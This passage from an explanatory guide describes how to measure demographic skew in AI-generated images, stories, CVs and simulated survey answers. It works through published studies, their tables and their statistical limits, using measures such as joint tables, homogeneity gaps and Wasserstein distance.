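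An accurate generator can have low entropy. If it showed women as 5.1% of firefighters, their actual share in the United States, it would score 0.29 on that prompt. For "a happy person", another kind of prompt OpenAI used, an accurate generator would score close to 1. The addendum gives examples of the prompts but no full list, so outsiders can't work out what an accurate generator would have scored overall.

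OpenAI had no target balance. It wrote that the data didn't suggest a single correct one, and that its choices might not match the population of any particular region. It eventually aimed to fit the results of underspecified prompts more closely to each user's location. Measuring progress towards that aim would require a reference distribution for each place, which neither entropy nor the heterogeneous share provides.

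A developer could raise both scores by varying race and sex at random, but the model would then make historical mistakes like those Google's Gemini made in 2024. To check for this, OpenAI also ran prompts whose wording settles who should appear, such as "the founding fathers", for which the ideal entropy is 0. It counted how often the people shown had the expected traits. DALL-E 3 scored 92% and GPT-4o 97%.

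OpenAI considered the test saturated, meaning that it could measure little further improvement. That may be fair, since a perfect generator would also score 97% if the classifier misread 3% of faces. But if the remaining errors are real and independent, a user who asks for four images would get at least one incorrect image about 11% of the time. The addendum doesn't report how many prompts the test contained.

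### What developers publish

In the same addendum, OpenAI called the heterogeneous share and entropy its key metrics for future progress on gender. Its system cards for two later image models, ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) and ChatGPT Images 2.5 (September 2026), report neither metric, nor any other figures on the sex, race or skin tone of the people in the images. The 2.0 card reports how well the safety system catches images that break the company's rules. The 2.5 card breaks such results down into nine categories, including sexual content, violence and hate, and adds significance tests. OpenAI may still run the demographic tests internally, but outsiders can't tell from these cards whether the newer models are better or worse than GPT-4o.

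Google has followed a similar path. *Imagen 3* (2024), Google's technical report on an earlier image model, was fairly detailed. A team separate from the developers generated 100 images for each of 140 professions with Imagen 3 and its predecessor.

| Result | Imagen 2 | Imagen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Women, where the label was confident | 30% | 36% |
| Lightest skin tones (Monk 1–3) | 71% | 59% |
| Darkest skin tones (Monk 9–10) | 0% | 0.3% |
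| Under 35, among women | 94% | 86% |
| Under 35, among men | 64% | 60% |

Women in these images were much more likely than men to look young. The age figures are the most useful part because separate counts of sex and age would miss this skew.

Google's developers ran their own test with general prompts about people. They reported the share of prompts with *homogeneous* outputs, where every image falls into the same category, which is the opposite of OpenAI's measure. As Google pointed out, this share can reveal stereotyping that an overall average hides. If a list has as many stereotypically female jobs as male ones, a generator that follows every stereotype can still show about half women overall.

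For gender, the share of prompts with homogeneous results fell from 50% with Imagen 2 to 15% with Imagen 3, while the overall share of men fell only from 67% to 63%. Both can be true because a few exceptions are enough for a prompt to count as mixed. A reader who saw only the first result would think the model had changed far more than it had. Google didn't state how many images it made per prompt in this test, so the 15% isn't comparable with the 54% of GPT-4o's prompts that gave only one sex. Google also didn't compare the results of either test with a real population.

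Later Google documents give no such numbers. Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025), for the family that includes the model Mucher and colleagues tested, says specialist teams evaluated representation but doesn't report their findings. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) give scores, with margins of error, for skills such as drawing text and editing characters, but no figures on who appears in the images. Google has since released a newer model, Nano Banana 2.1, which now powers its image app Google Pics (Gangwar, *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text*, 2026).

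Outsiders who want such figures for a recent model may have to produce them themselves. The University of Virginia's *Audit Image Generators for Racial and Skin Tone Bias* is a public version of Mucher and colleagues' audit. It works with any image model on Replicate, a service for running AI models. A full run generates 15,000 images one at a time, matching the original study's total. It takes hours, and the user pays for the images.

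## Checking combinations of traits and how people are portrayed

Separate counts of sex, race and age can all match the reference while a whole group of people is missing. Suppose the reference is 50% women and 20% Black people, and a tester finds exactly 50 women and 20 Black people in 100 images. The images could still look like this:

| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 20 | 20 |
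| Not Black | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The separate counts are the totals at the edges of the table, and they are consistent with any number of Black women from 0 to 20. In general, if two traits have shares *a* and *b*, the share of people with both can be anywhere from *a* + *b* − 1 (or 0, if that is negative) to the smaller of *a* and *b*. To find the real number, the tester has to fill in the middle cells, which make up the *joint table*.

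The number of cells in a joint table grows quickly as traits are added. Two sexes, four racial groups and three age bands give 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 cells, so 100 images average about four per cell.

Each cell also needs a reference, and official figures for combinations often don't exist. Testers then multiply the separate shares to get the *independence baseline*, the share to expect if the traits were unrelated. In the example, it is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10% Black women. Testers can multiply the population's shares to check whether a group is rarer in the images than in the world, or the generator's own shares to check whether the group is rarer than expected from the separate counts.

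### Young Black women in eight open models

Wei, Gulati and colleagues calculated both baselines for *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*. They tested eight downloadable models, four from Western developers (FLUX Schnell, Proteus, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and SANA 1.5) and four from Chinese ones (Hunyuan-DiT, Qwen-Image, Kolors and Wan2.1). Each model made 1,000 portraits of "a person" and 1,000 more for each of six emotions, such as "a sad person". The classifier FairFace labelled the resulting 56,000 faces. The reference was the world's population in 2024.

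Even when each trait was counted separately, the results for "a person" were far from the reference. People aged 20 to 39 made up more than 80% of the faces in six models. The share of women ranged from 3% for Proteus to 95% for SANA. More than 80% of the faces from Proteus, SANA and Kolors were white, compared with about 11% in the reference. In the table combining the traits, an average of 16.5 of the 24 cells held fewer than 10 of a model's 1,000 faces. FairFace labeled none of the 8,000 faces as a Black woman aged 60 or over.

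The researchers paid most attention to young Black women, with "young" meaning under 40. Multiplying the world's shares of young people, women and Black people gives 0.627 × 0.497 × 0.169, or 5.27%. The eight models averaged 1.3%. The next table compares each model's result with a baseline calculated the same way from that model's own shares.

| Model | Under 40 | Women | Black | Young Black women expected | Young Black women found |
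|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 78.5% | 36.0% | 8.8% | 2.49% | 1.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 97.4% | 17.2% | 13.9% | 2.33% | 0.6% |
| Qwen-Image | 82.1% | 12.7% | 20.1% | 2.10% | 1.7% |
| Wan2.1 | 98.1% | 47.2% | 20.0% | 9.26% | 6.4% |
| Other four models | 92–100% | 3–95% | 0–0.9% | 0–0.13% | 0% |

A count of race alone would have revealed the problem in the last row, because those models showed almost no Black people at all. The joint table adds information only in the other four rows.

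For FLUX, the expected share is 0.785 × 0.360 × 0.088, or 2.49%, which is about 25 young Black women in 1,000 faces. FairFace classified 19 faces that way. Chance could explain the gap, since 19 in 1,000 fits a true share anywhere from about 1.2% to 3.0%, though Wei and colleagues treat it as a loss that the separate counts would miss. Chance could also explain the gap they report for Qwen-Image. Stable Diffusion 3.5 is a much better example of such a loss, with 6 young Black women when the expected number was 23.

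Wan2.1 also showed fewer young Black women than we would expect from its own shares of each trait. It showed 64 rather than 93, a gap too large for chance. The paper presents Wan2.1 as the model that got this right, and it is the only one above the world baseline of 5.27% (the paper also states, wrongly, that no model reaches it). Those 64 were more than half of the 106 young Black women in the whole set. The average share across the other seven models was 0.6%.

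### Testing the 5.27% baseline

The world baseline rests on three simplifications, and they don't all push in the same direction.

The baseline treats age and race as independent, but sub-Saharan Africa, where most people in the "Black" category live, has a much younger population than the rest of the world. If 80% of that category were under 40 instead of 62.7%, the baseline would rise to 0.80 × 0.497 × 0.169, or 6.7%. Assuming independence probably makes the shortfall look smaller than it is.

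Counting everyone under 40 as young has the opposite effect. It includes babies and schoolchildren, but someone who asks for a portrait of "a person" most likely expects an adult. Roughly 30% of the world's people are between 20 and 39. Counting only them as young lowers the baseline to about 2.5%, so the models' average of 1.3% is around half the baseline instead of a quarter.

The UN doesn't publish the world's population by race, so Wei and colleagues assigned race largely by region. They counted sub-Saharan Africa as Black and Europe and Northern America as white, for example, and used census figures to adjust the United States and Canada. Black Brazilians are counted under "Others" with the rest of Latin America, so the 16.9% figure for Black people is probably a little low.

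"A quarter of the expected share" is therefore a rough estimate. Still, seven of the eight models are below even the 2.5% baseline, and four of those are at zero. The evidence for an excess of young adults is stronger still, because the excess remained when the researchers switched to American and European figures for the Western models and Chinese figures for the Chinese ones. The same switch brought FLUX and SANA closer to their reference figures on race.

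Wei and colleagues also conclude that Western and Chinese models have converged on similar biases. The averages look similar, with women making up 38% of the faces from the Western models and 47% of those from the Chinese ones. But the Western average combines opposite skews that cancel out, since women made up 95% of SANA's faces and 3% of Proteus's. It would be safer to conclude that a model's country of origin is a poor guide to its skew.

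### Emotion words and prompt language

Adding an emotion to the prompt changed who appeared as well as their expression. These are the shares across all eight models:

| Prompt | Men | White | Black | Aged 40 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a person | 58% | 49% | 8% | 8% |
| a happy person | 58% | 43% | 19% | 6% |
| a sad person | 74% | 73% | 3% | 21% |
| a fearful person | 73% | 82% | 4% | 24% |
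| a surprised person | 80% | 84% | 3% | 0.4% |
| a disgusted person | 91% | 81% | 1% | 43% |
| an angry person | 95% | 63% | 13% | 59% |

All four negative emotions raised the shares of men, white people and people over 40. People tend to associate anger with men but sadness and fear with women, so the models weren't simply copying familiar stereotypes. Negative feeling can't be the whole explanation either, because surprise, which isn't negative, raised the shares of men and white people more than sadness did. Anger also raised the share of Black people and reduced the share of Asian people from 26% to 2%.

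Discarded images don't fully explain the high share of men in the row for fear. Several models drew frightened people with their hands over their faces, and the researchers replaced any image without a detectable face. They replaced 29% of Wan2.1's fearful images, 21% of Stable Diffusion's, and about 7.5% across the eight models. Even if every discarded image had shown a woman, men would still have made up 68% of the fearful people, compared with 58% for "a person".

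Women were 46.2% of the faces Kolors generated from an English prompt, but 0.3% of those it generated from a direct Chinese translation with no gender markers. The other three Chinese models kept roughly the same balance of men and women in both languages. An English-only audit would have listed Kolors as one of the two most balanced models on gender. Since the Chinese result comes from a single sentence, it's not clear whether the language or the particular wording caused it. Wording can have a large effect even within one language. In Balestri's test, switching between English near-synonyms for "a person" moved GPT Image 1.5's results by more than 70 points. Testing several Chinese wordings would show whether the language or the wording was responsible.

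### Smiles, framing and head tilt

A generator can show the right number of women and still portray them differently from men. In *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) measured three features of pictures of women that psychologists have linked to low status: a face that fills less of the frame, a bigger smile and a head tilted to one side. They made 1,344 images with DALL·E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) in two rounds in March and April 2025. The prompt for 768 of the images was either "color portrait photograph of a man" or "color portrait photograph of a woman".

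| Measure | Men | Women | Where the difference appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face as a share of the image | 13% | 10% | DALL·E 3 and Midjourney |
| Curve of the lips when smiling | 14.0° | 16.6° | DALL·E 3 and SDXL |
| Sideways tilt of the head | 5.6° | 7.7° | DALL·E 3, and slightly in SDXL |

The researchers had planned to count smiles, but everyone smiled in DALL·E 3's portraits, as did 97% of people in SDXL's, and almost nobody did in Midjourney's. The count was useless for comparing groups, so they measured the angle at the corners of the mouth instead. Testers could easily run into this problem with other yes-or-no measures, since a generator's strong style can give nearly everyone the same result.

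The study shows that the generators portray men and women differently, but not that they exaggerate a real difference. Women also smile more than men in real portraits; Weinmann and colleagues cite a study of a century of American school yearbooks that found this. Testing for exaggeration would require measuring the same angles in photographs.

The other 576 images tested how trait words affect who appears. Women were 73% of the people for "person", 71% for "warm person" and 23% for "competent person". In SDXL's images, the number of women fell from 56 out of 64 for "person" to none out of 64 for "competent person". The result for "warm" may not measure the effect of the personality trait, because some of the generators could have interpreted the word as temperature and drawn people in woolly hats.

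### Nationalities and objects

In *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, Alsudais (2025) asked DALL·E 3 for pictures of a couple from each of 208 countries cooking at home and a group from each country playing soccer in a park. At least one person wore traditional clothing in 53% of the cooking pictures and 27% of the soccer pictures. Among the soccer pictures, the share was 81% for the Middle East and North Africa and zero for North America.

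No survey records what couples around the world wear to cook, so there is nothing to compare the 53% with. For soccer, Alsudais also checked whether the players' clothes were practical for the game. They were impractical in 17% of all the soccer pictures and in 52% of those for the Middle East and North Africa. People rarely play soccer in robes or suits anywhere, so this is good evidence of a stereotype even without reference figures. The study has only one picture per country and activity, so it can't support a claim about any single country. No second person checked Alsudais's clothing labels.

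Three programs that rate how well an image fits its prompt, including CLIP, gave higher scores to the cooking pictures with traditional clothing, although the prompt didn't specify clothing. A developer who used such scores to pick the best image would end up with more stereotyped images.

Stereotypes can also appear in pictures with no people in them. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested prompts for objects, such as "car for women" or "laptop for elderly". Each of eight objects was paired with nine groups and also prompted with no group. Five models each made 20 images per prompt, for a total of 8,000. A vision-language model then recorded eight attributes of each image, such as colour and body type. Cars for men were mostly sedans, and cars for women were mostly compacts or hatchbacks. The model Flux.2 Pro made all 20 of its laptops for women rose gold. For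 "cup for women", Flux.2 Pro and Google's Imagen 4 produced menstrual cups.

The headline figure is that all 20 images shared an attribute in 26.6% of the combinations of object, model and group. This seems less alarming than it sounds, because the total appears to include prompts that named no group, and attributes such as whether there was text in the background. The paper reports 852 uniform cases, which is 26.6% of 3,200, the number of prompts across the five models (400) times the number of attributes (8). The figure would therefore include cases that aren't stereotypes, such as 20 pictures of a toaster with no text behind it.

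The comparison with the unlabelled objects is more informative. When the prompt named no group, the objects looked, on average, most like those for middle-aged people and white people, and least like those for elderly people and women. Choi and colleagues had no data on what these groups actually buy, so they can't say how much of the difference reflects real preferences, but real preferences wouldn't explain why 20 out of 20 laptops were rose gold.

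### Disability

The prompt "a person with a disability" doesn't specify which disability, just as "a doctor" doesn't specify the person's sex. In *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models*, Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared images to find which disability the models show by default. They generated 100 images for this prompt with SDXL and 100 with DALL·E 3, and did the same for a person with mobility impairment, a blind person and a deaf person. They used CLIP to turn each image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that can be compared using cosine similarity. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the general images and each specific set.

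| Compared with | SDXL | DALL·E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility impairment | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Deaf | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Blind | 0.81 | 0.80 |

Only the differences within a column matter, because any two photographs of a person have a lot in common. In both models, the general images were most similar to the mobility impairment images, by a larger margin in SDXL. CLIP also responds to lighting and background, so similar settings could explain some of that margin. The similarity scores also can't be converted into a share of images. Counting the wheelchairs in the 100 general images would have been a simpler test, and a tester could compare that count with health statistics.

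A second experiment compared the mood of images of people with depression, anxiety or bipolar disorder with that of images of people with physical or sensory disabilities. One program described each image's overall mood, and another classified the descriptions as positive, neutral or negative. The second program classified 99% of SDXL's images of people with mental disorders and 88% of DALL·E 3's as negative, compared with 34% and 63% for physical and sensory disabilities. Three human raters broadly agreed. When shown one image of each kind, they picked the one depicting a mental disorder as more negative in 46 of 48 judgments for SDXL and 41 of 48 for DALL·E 3. Some of this difference is to be expected, since depression is partly defined by low mood.

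The raters disagreed with the program about which generator's images were gloomier, choosing DALL·E 3's in 66 of 93 judgments. Tian and colleagues suspect that the program missed dark rooms and hunched postures. One rater accounts for much of the result, choosing DALL·E 3's image 27 times out of 31, while the other two were close enough to an even split that chance could explain their choices. The gap between mental and physical conditions was 65 points for SDXL and 25 for DALL·E 3, which counts against the paper's suggestion that DALL·E 3's safeguards widened it. None of the raters were recruited for having a disability, so the study can't show how disabled people would judge the images.

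### Measuring whether a group looks like one type

The same embeddings can measure *within-group similarity*, or how alike the images of one group are. For two embeddings *x* and *y*, cosine similarity is

(*x* · *y*) / (|*x*| |*y*|),

where the top multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom divides out their lengths. The tester calculates this for every pair of images in the group and takes the average. For 48 women that means 48 × 47 / 2, or 1,128 pairs. The tester then does the same for pairs made up of one image from the group and one from outside it. Mucher and colleagues, in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, call the difference between the two averages the *homogeneity gap*.

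Suppose a generator makes 100 images of scientists and shows the right number of women, 48. The average similarity is 0.50 between two women's faces, 0.35 between two men's faces, and 0.30 between a woman's face and a man's. The homogeneity gap is 0.20 for women (0.50 − 0.30) and 0.05 for men (0.35 − 0.30), so the generator may be drawing women as one type even though it shows the right number of them.

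Face-recognition embeddings respond mainly to facial features, so they suit testing whether the same face recurs. CLIP embeddings reflect the whole scene, so they also pick up repeated clothes, settings or wheelchairs. The groups should come from the same prompts, so that a difference in prompts can't explain the resemblance.

*NAMESAKES* (2026), a study of whether generators memorise the faces of named people, points out that similarity scores are also less reliable for some groups, because the face-recognition programs that produce them work less well for those groups. A program that has trouble telling Black people apart will give different Black faces high similarity scores, and a tester could mistake the program's weakness for a stereotype in the generator.

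Running real photographs through the same program helps to separate the generator's lack of variety from differences between groups that also appear in real photographs. Suppose generated faces have an average similarity score of 0.60 for Black people and 0.50 for white people, while photographs of different real people average 0.40 and 0.30. The generated faces are then 0.20 too similar in both groups, so the generator lacks variety, but the extra 0.10 for Black faces also appears in the photographs.

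## Testing the people in generated text

A story can refer to a character as "the doctor" throughout without specifying a sex, whereas a picture of a doctor has to show a particular person. Tests of text therefore need a category for characters whose sex, age or race is unspecified, which tests of images mostly don't need. Whether a tester counts or drops those characters can change the result considerably.

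The steps are otherwise the same as for images. The prompt might ask for a short story about a nurse, a profile of an engineer or a CV for an accountant. Labour statistics are a suitable reference for CVs and profiles, since both describe workers. For stories, the closest equivalent is a set of stories written by people, which the tester can take from published books or collect by giving volunteers the same prompt.

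Language models can also stand in for survey respondents. A researcher can tell a model to answer a survey as a 45-year-old electrician from Ohio, then repeat this for hundreds of other descriptions. Testers compare the answers of these *simulated respondents* with those from a real survey.

### Extracting the characters

English pronouns usually reveal a character's sex, but testers have to work out which character each pronoun refers to. "The bear met the farmer, and she gave him some honey" has one feminine and one masculine pronoun, and counting them doesn't show which refers to the bear. Testers use *coreference resolution*, in which a program uses context to link each pronoun to a character. The program makes mistakes, as image classifiers do, so the tester should check a sample of its results by hand.

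Names are weaker evidence. A tester can look up how often parents give a name to girls and to boys, but "Alex" could be either, and "Andrea" is usually a woman in Germany and a man in Italy. Many CVs don't state an age, though a graduation year gives a rough one. Roles take the most judgement. A program that finds a "she" in a hospital story must still identify whether the word refers to the surgeon or the patient's mother.

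### Animals in very short stories

Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, tested six language models on talking animals because they expected developers to have paid less attention to animals than to doctors or flight attendants. Each model had to continue, in up to three sentences, a story in which an animal says a line such as "I must go to the river" and then arrives. The researchers ran each combination of seven animals and four places 50 times at two or three temperatures (a setting for how random the output is), producing 23,800 stories. A coreference program identified the pronouns referring to the animal. On 200 hand-labelled stories, it scored an average of 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

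In the table, "neutral" covers stories that call the animal "it" or only repeat its name. The last column follows from the two before it.

| Writer | Neutral | Masculine | Feminine | Feminine share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
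| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| All six models | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 5% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

The last row comes from 1,327 people who completed nearly the same line for The Pudding's *Bears Will Be Boys* (2025), a data-journalism project that Walsh worked on. The project also covered about 300 popular children's books, in which 66.1% of the animals were "he" and 31.3% were "she". The paper uses the survey as its baseline, although the university's press release, *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (UW News, 2026), opens with the books.

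The survey is the better comparison for the models' stories. Only 2.6% of the animals in the books were neither "he" nor "she", compared with 46.7% of those in the survey, probably because pronouns are easier to avoid in three sentences than in a whole book. Compared with the books, the models would look far too neutral simply because their stories were short. The books are a fairer comparison if only gendered animals are counted. Of these, 32% are feminine in the books, 25% in the survey and 5% in the models' stories.

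Finkley and colleagues report that the models were six times less likely than people to imagine a feminine animal. That figure compares the models' stories about all four places with a survey that asked people only about the river. In the models' river stories, 65.6% of the animals were neutral, 31.6% masculine and 2.8% feminine, so the models were about five times less likely than people to imagine a feminine animal there. The total variation distance between these shares and the survey's is 0.19. The models' neutral share was 19 percentage points higher than people's, their feminine share 11 points lower and their masculine share 8 points lower. The feminine share fell further even though people wrote three times as many masculine animals as feminine ones.

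The paper's title refers to its main argument, that models which favour neutral language to avoid bias can end up erasing women. The table only partly supports this. OLMo 3 was the most neutral model, yet its gendered animals came closest to the human balance, while Gemini and GPT-5.1 were the least neutral and among the most skewed. Six models are too few to settle the question, and nobody made the same model more or less neutral to test the effect. Walsh describes as a hypothesis the idea that developers use neutrality to avoid bias, and told UW News that "we can only poke at them from the outside".

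The shortage of feminine animals is much better established. Only 8 of 3,400 bears (0.2%) and 19 of 3,400 dogs (0.6%) were feminine, compared with 11% and 13% in the survey, and more than half of all the feminine animals were cats. But every story continued the same sentence, and there was no mention of children in the prompt, so the results may not hold when a parent asks for a full bedtime story.

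### Stories for sons and daughters

Parents often mention their child in a prompt, which can change the story even if they don't specify the main character. In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models for bedtime stories of 100 to 200 words, using pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the listener was a daughter or a son. Between pairs, they varied the family's country of origin and the storyteller's role. They analysed 62,873 stories, using published word lists to count words for *agency*, such as striving and achieving, and for *communion*, such as caring and belonging.

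| Words per 1,000 | Daughters | Sons |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | 32.1 | 34.9 |
| Communion | 49.3 | 46.0 |

In a story of 150 words, that comes to about 4.8 agency words and 7.4 communion words for a daughter, and 5.2 and 6.9 for a son. No parent would notice this in a single story, but all 15 models with enough usable stories leaned the same way on the balance of the two kinds of word, and the lean was statistically significant in 14. Narrower word lists gave larger differences. The sons' stories had 19% more assertiveness words and 14% fewer sociability words than the daughters'.

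Muthukumarana and colleagues had no human-written stories to compare with, so the study can't show whether the models exaggerate what parents do. Its standard is a moral one, much like equal shares for images, that the child's sex should make no difference when the prompt says nothing about the child's interests. The counts also cover every character in the story, so the extra agency words may not describe the hero. The study provides almost no information about careers, because the whole set contained only 320 matching words.

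### Ages in online pictures and generated CVs

*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) found that women appeared younger than men across nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. Age suits this kind of test because, unlike warmth or competence, it has a true value. For celebrities whose real ages were known, the gap was 6.5 years in pictures from IMDb and 3.3 years in pictures from Wikipedia.

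American census data show no clear difference in age between working women and working men. The census had no figures for age by sex within each occupation, so Guilbeault and colleagues compared whole industries. In sales, women were older than men in every census year they examined, but Google's images showed the men as older. The celebrity pictures are weaker evidence of distortion because famous actresses may be younger than famous actors, though the pictures could still mislead people about workers.

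The researchers then had GPT-4o mini write 34,560 CVs in June 2024, 20 for each combination of 54 occupations and 32 names. The 16 women's and 16 men's names were matched for popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggest. On average, the women in the CVs were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience. When the prompt gave no name and the model had to supply a name and gender, the men were still 1.3 years older, so the choice of names can't explain the result.

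Guilbeault and colleagues describe this as amplification. The gap in the CVs is larger than the gap in the workforce, which is close to zero, but much smaller than the gap in the IMDb pictures. The study doesn't show that the gap in the CVs is larger than the gap in the training data. The workforce also may not be the right reference, because CVs come from job applicants, who may differ in age from people already in work.

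When GPT-4o mini scored the CVs from 1 to 100, older applicants tended to get higher scores. Ten extra years raised men's scores by about 0.4 points more than women's. Young women scored higher than young men. These effects are small, but a fraction of a point can decide who is shortlisted if most of the scores are close together.

A separate experiment tested whether pictures change beliefs. The researchers had 459 Americans search Google for pictures, either of occupations or of unrelated things such as guitars, and then estimate the average age of people in various occupations. Compared with the group that searched for unrelated things, people who had picked a picture of a woman guessed 1.75 years lower, and people who had picked a picture of a man guessed 0.64 years higher. The participants chose the pictures themselves, so part of the difference may come from what they already believed.

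### Silicon samples

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2023) popularized simulated respondents. The researchers wrote a short first-person backstory from the characteristics of each of thousands of real participants in American political surveys. OpenAI's GPT-3 then continued each backstory with an answer. They called the result a *silicon sample*.

The backstories correct for the fact that people who write on the internet are not a cross-section of the public. The share of a population that gives an answer is

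Σ (group's share of the population) × (share of the group giving the answer).

Suppose 70% of younger people and 40% of older people support a policy. If younger people wrote 80% of the text that a model learned from, the model's overall answer might be 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 64% support. But if only 40% of the country's adults are in the younger group, the right figure is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 52%. Taking the backstories from a representative survey corrects the group shares, but the estimates of support within each group still depend on the model's accuracy.

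Argyle and colleagues called a model's accuracy on those conditional answers *algorithmic fidelity* and set four criteria for it:

- People can't tell the generated answers from human ones.
- People can infer the backstory from the answer.
- The answer follows naturally from the backstory.
- Ideas, demographics and behaviour are related to one another as they are in human data.

In their first study, GPT-3 and real people each listed four words to describe Democrats and four to describe Republicans. Human judges thought a person had written 61.7% of the people's lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. This is good evidence on the first criterion, but it has the same weakness as checking generated images one at a time. A judge who sees one plausible list can't tell whether the model would give nearly the same list for every Republican.

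In the same year, Santurkar and colleagues released OpinionQA, a benchmark that measures how closely the opinions in a model's answers match the public's. According to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), Bisbee and colleagues (2024) showed that simulated answers can misrepresent how much opinions vary, both in the whole population and within subgroups. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) says that studies consistently find too little variance. It also cites Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), among others, for the related problem of flattening, in which a group's simulated members all answer much like its typical member.

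### Distance between answers on an ordered scale

Total variation distance is a poor fit for survey answers, because it ignores their order. Changing an answer from "agree" to "strongly agree" counts the same as changing it to "strongly disagree". The *Wasserstein distance* takes the order into account. On a scale from 1 to *K*, let *F*(*k*) be the share of people who answer *k* or lower, and *G*(*k*) the same share for the model. The distance is

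*W* = Σ |*F*(*k*) − *G*(*k*)|, summed over *k* from 1 to *K* − 1.

It is the average number of steps answers would have to move for the two sets to match, assuming all steps are the same size.

Suppose survey respondents rate how much they agree that a city should ban cars from its centre, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A tester then compares their answers with those from two models.

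| Answer | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 0% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 15% |
| 3 | 25% | 55% | 20% |
| 4 | 25% | 25% | 30% |
| 5 | 15% | 0% | 25% |
| Average | 3.05 | 3.05 | 3.45 |
| Standard deviation | 1.28 | 0.67 | 1.28 |
| Distance from people | – | 0.60 | 0.40 |

For model A, the running totals up to answers 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 0%, 20%, 75% and 100%. For people they are 15%, 35%, 60% and 85%. Each pair differs by 15 points, so *W* is 4 × 0.15, or 0.60.

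Model A gets the average exactly right but is still further from the public than model B, whose average is off by 0.40. Three in ten people hold a strong view, but model A generates no one who does, so a city council that relied on it would expect a mild debate.

The narrow spread would also mislead anyone who used it to plan a real survey. The number of people needed to detect a given difference grows with the square of the standard deviation. By model A's figures, a study that needs 400 people would seem to need about 109.

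As with other distances, sampling error alone produces a value above zero. The easiest check is to compare the model's distance with that of a second, equally large group of real people.

### A test with instant noodles

Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of comparison in *Beyond Averages*, using an unpublished Korean survey from 2010 that the models are unlikely to have seen in training. In the survey, 52 people in their twenties said, for each of 12 promotions for instant noodles, whether they would buy, which of three brands they would choose and how many packs they would take.

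The researchers compared ten models with simple baselines made from the human answers. One baseline uses the same mix of answers for every promotion, pooled over all 12. Another gives everyone the average human answer for each promotion, so its average is perfect and its spread is zero.

| Number of packs | Error in the average | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled human answers | 0.58 | 0.64 |
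| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.73 | 1.81 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.90 | 1.97 |
| Everyone gives the average | 0 | 2.67 |

Qwen3-VL-8B had the most accurate averages of the ten models, but its distribution was further from the human one than Gemini's was. No model did nearly as well as the pooled answers. That baseline is demanding because it uses the survey that the model is supposed to replace, and because the promotions changed people's answers only modestly. But it still shows how much of the distance between the models' answers and people's comes from the models' answers varying too little.

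The models matched people's brand choices much better. The best model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, had a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.014 from the human choices, compared with 0.074 for the pooled answers, and its brand shares closely followed people's as promotions changed (a correlation of 0.96). But the prompt made the task easier by including each person's stated preferences, such as 50% for one brand and 30% for another, so the model only had to adjust them for the promotion. Comparing the model with a baseline built from those preferences would have been a harder test.

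Asking the models to reason before answering made the match slightly worse. Moon and colleagues suggest that writing a justification commits the model to one answer, which further narrows the spread of answers.

### Current models

In the broadest recent test, *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) gave 47 language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, a workplace survey that 263 Lithuanian employees had answered. Each model answered 68 questions in the role of each of 100 of those employees, using a profile that listed eleven facts such as age, education, position and the size of the organisation.

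| Measure | People | Median model |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers (people = 1) | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Answers at either end of the scale | 27% | 3% |
| Answers at the midpoint | 21% | 38% |
| Average correlation between questions | 0.22 | 0.36 |

Model A in the car-ban example has about the same relative spread as the median model here.

The last row shows that the simulated employees were also too consistent. Real people are fairly inconsistent, and someone who likes their job may still dislike a recent reorganisation. The extra consistency makes relationships between attitudes look stronger than they are. Among GPT-5.4 mini's employees, attitudes to change correlated with job performance at 0.75, compared with 0.37 among real employees.

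Newer models did no better. The spread was 0.46 for the 11 most recent models and 0.56 for the older ones. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė treat this comparison as exploratory, and the difference isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons they made. On their overall similarity score, the newest release scored below an earlier one in eight of ten product lines, and in five the drop was larger than the noise. Some of the drops depend on one unstable part of the score. Claude Opus fell from 0.74 to 0.61 between versions 4.8 and 5.5, but by only 0.02 with that part left out. The researchers suspect that training for moderate answers is the cause, but they didn't test this.

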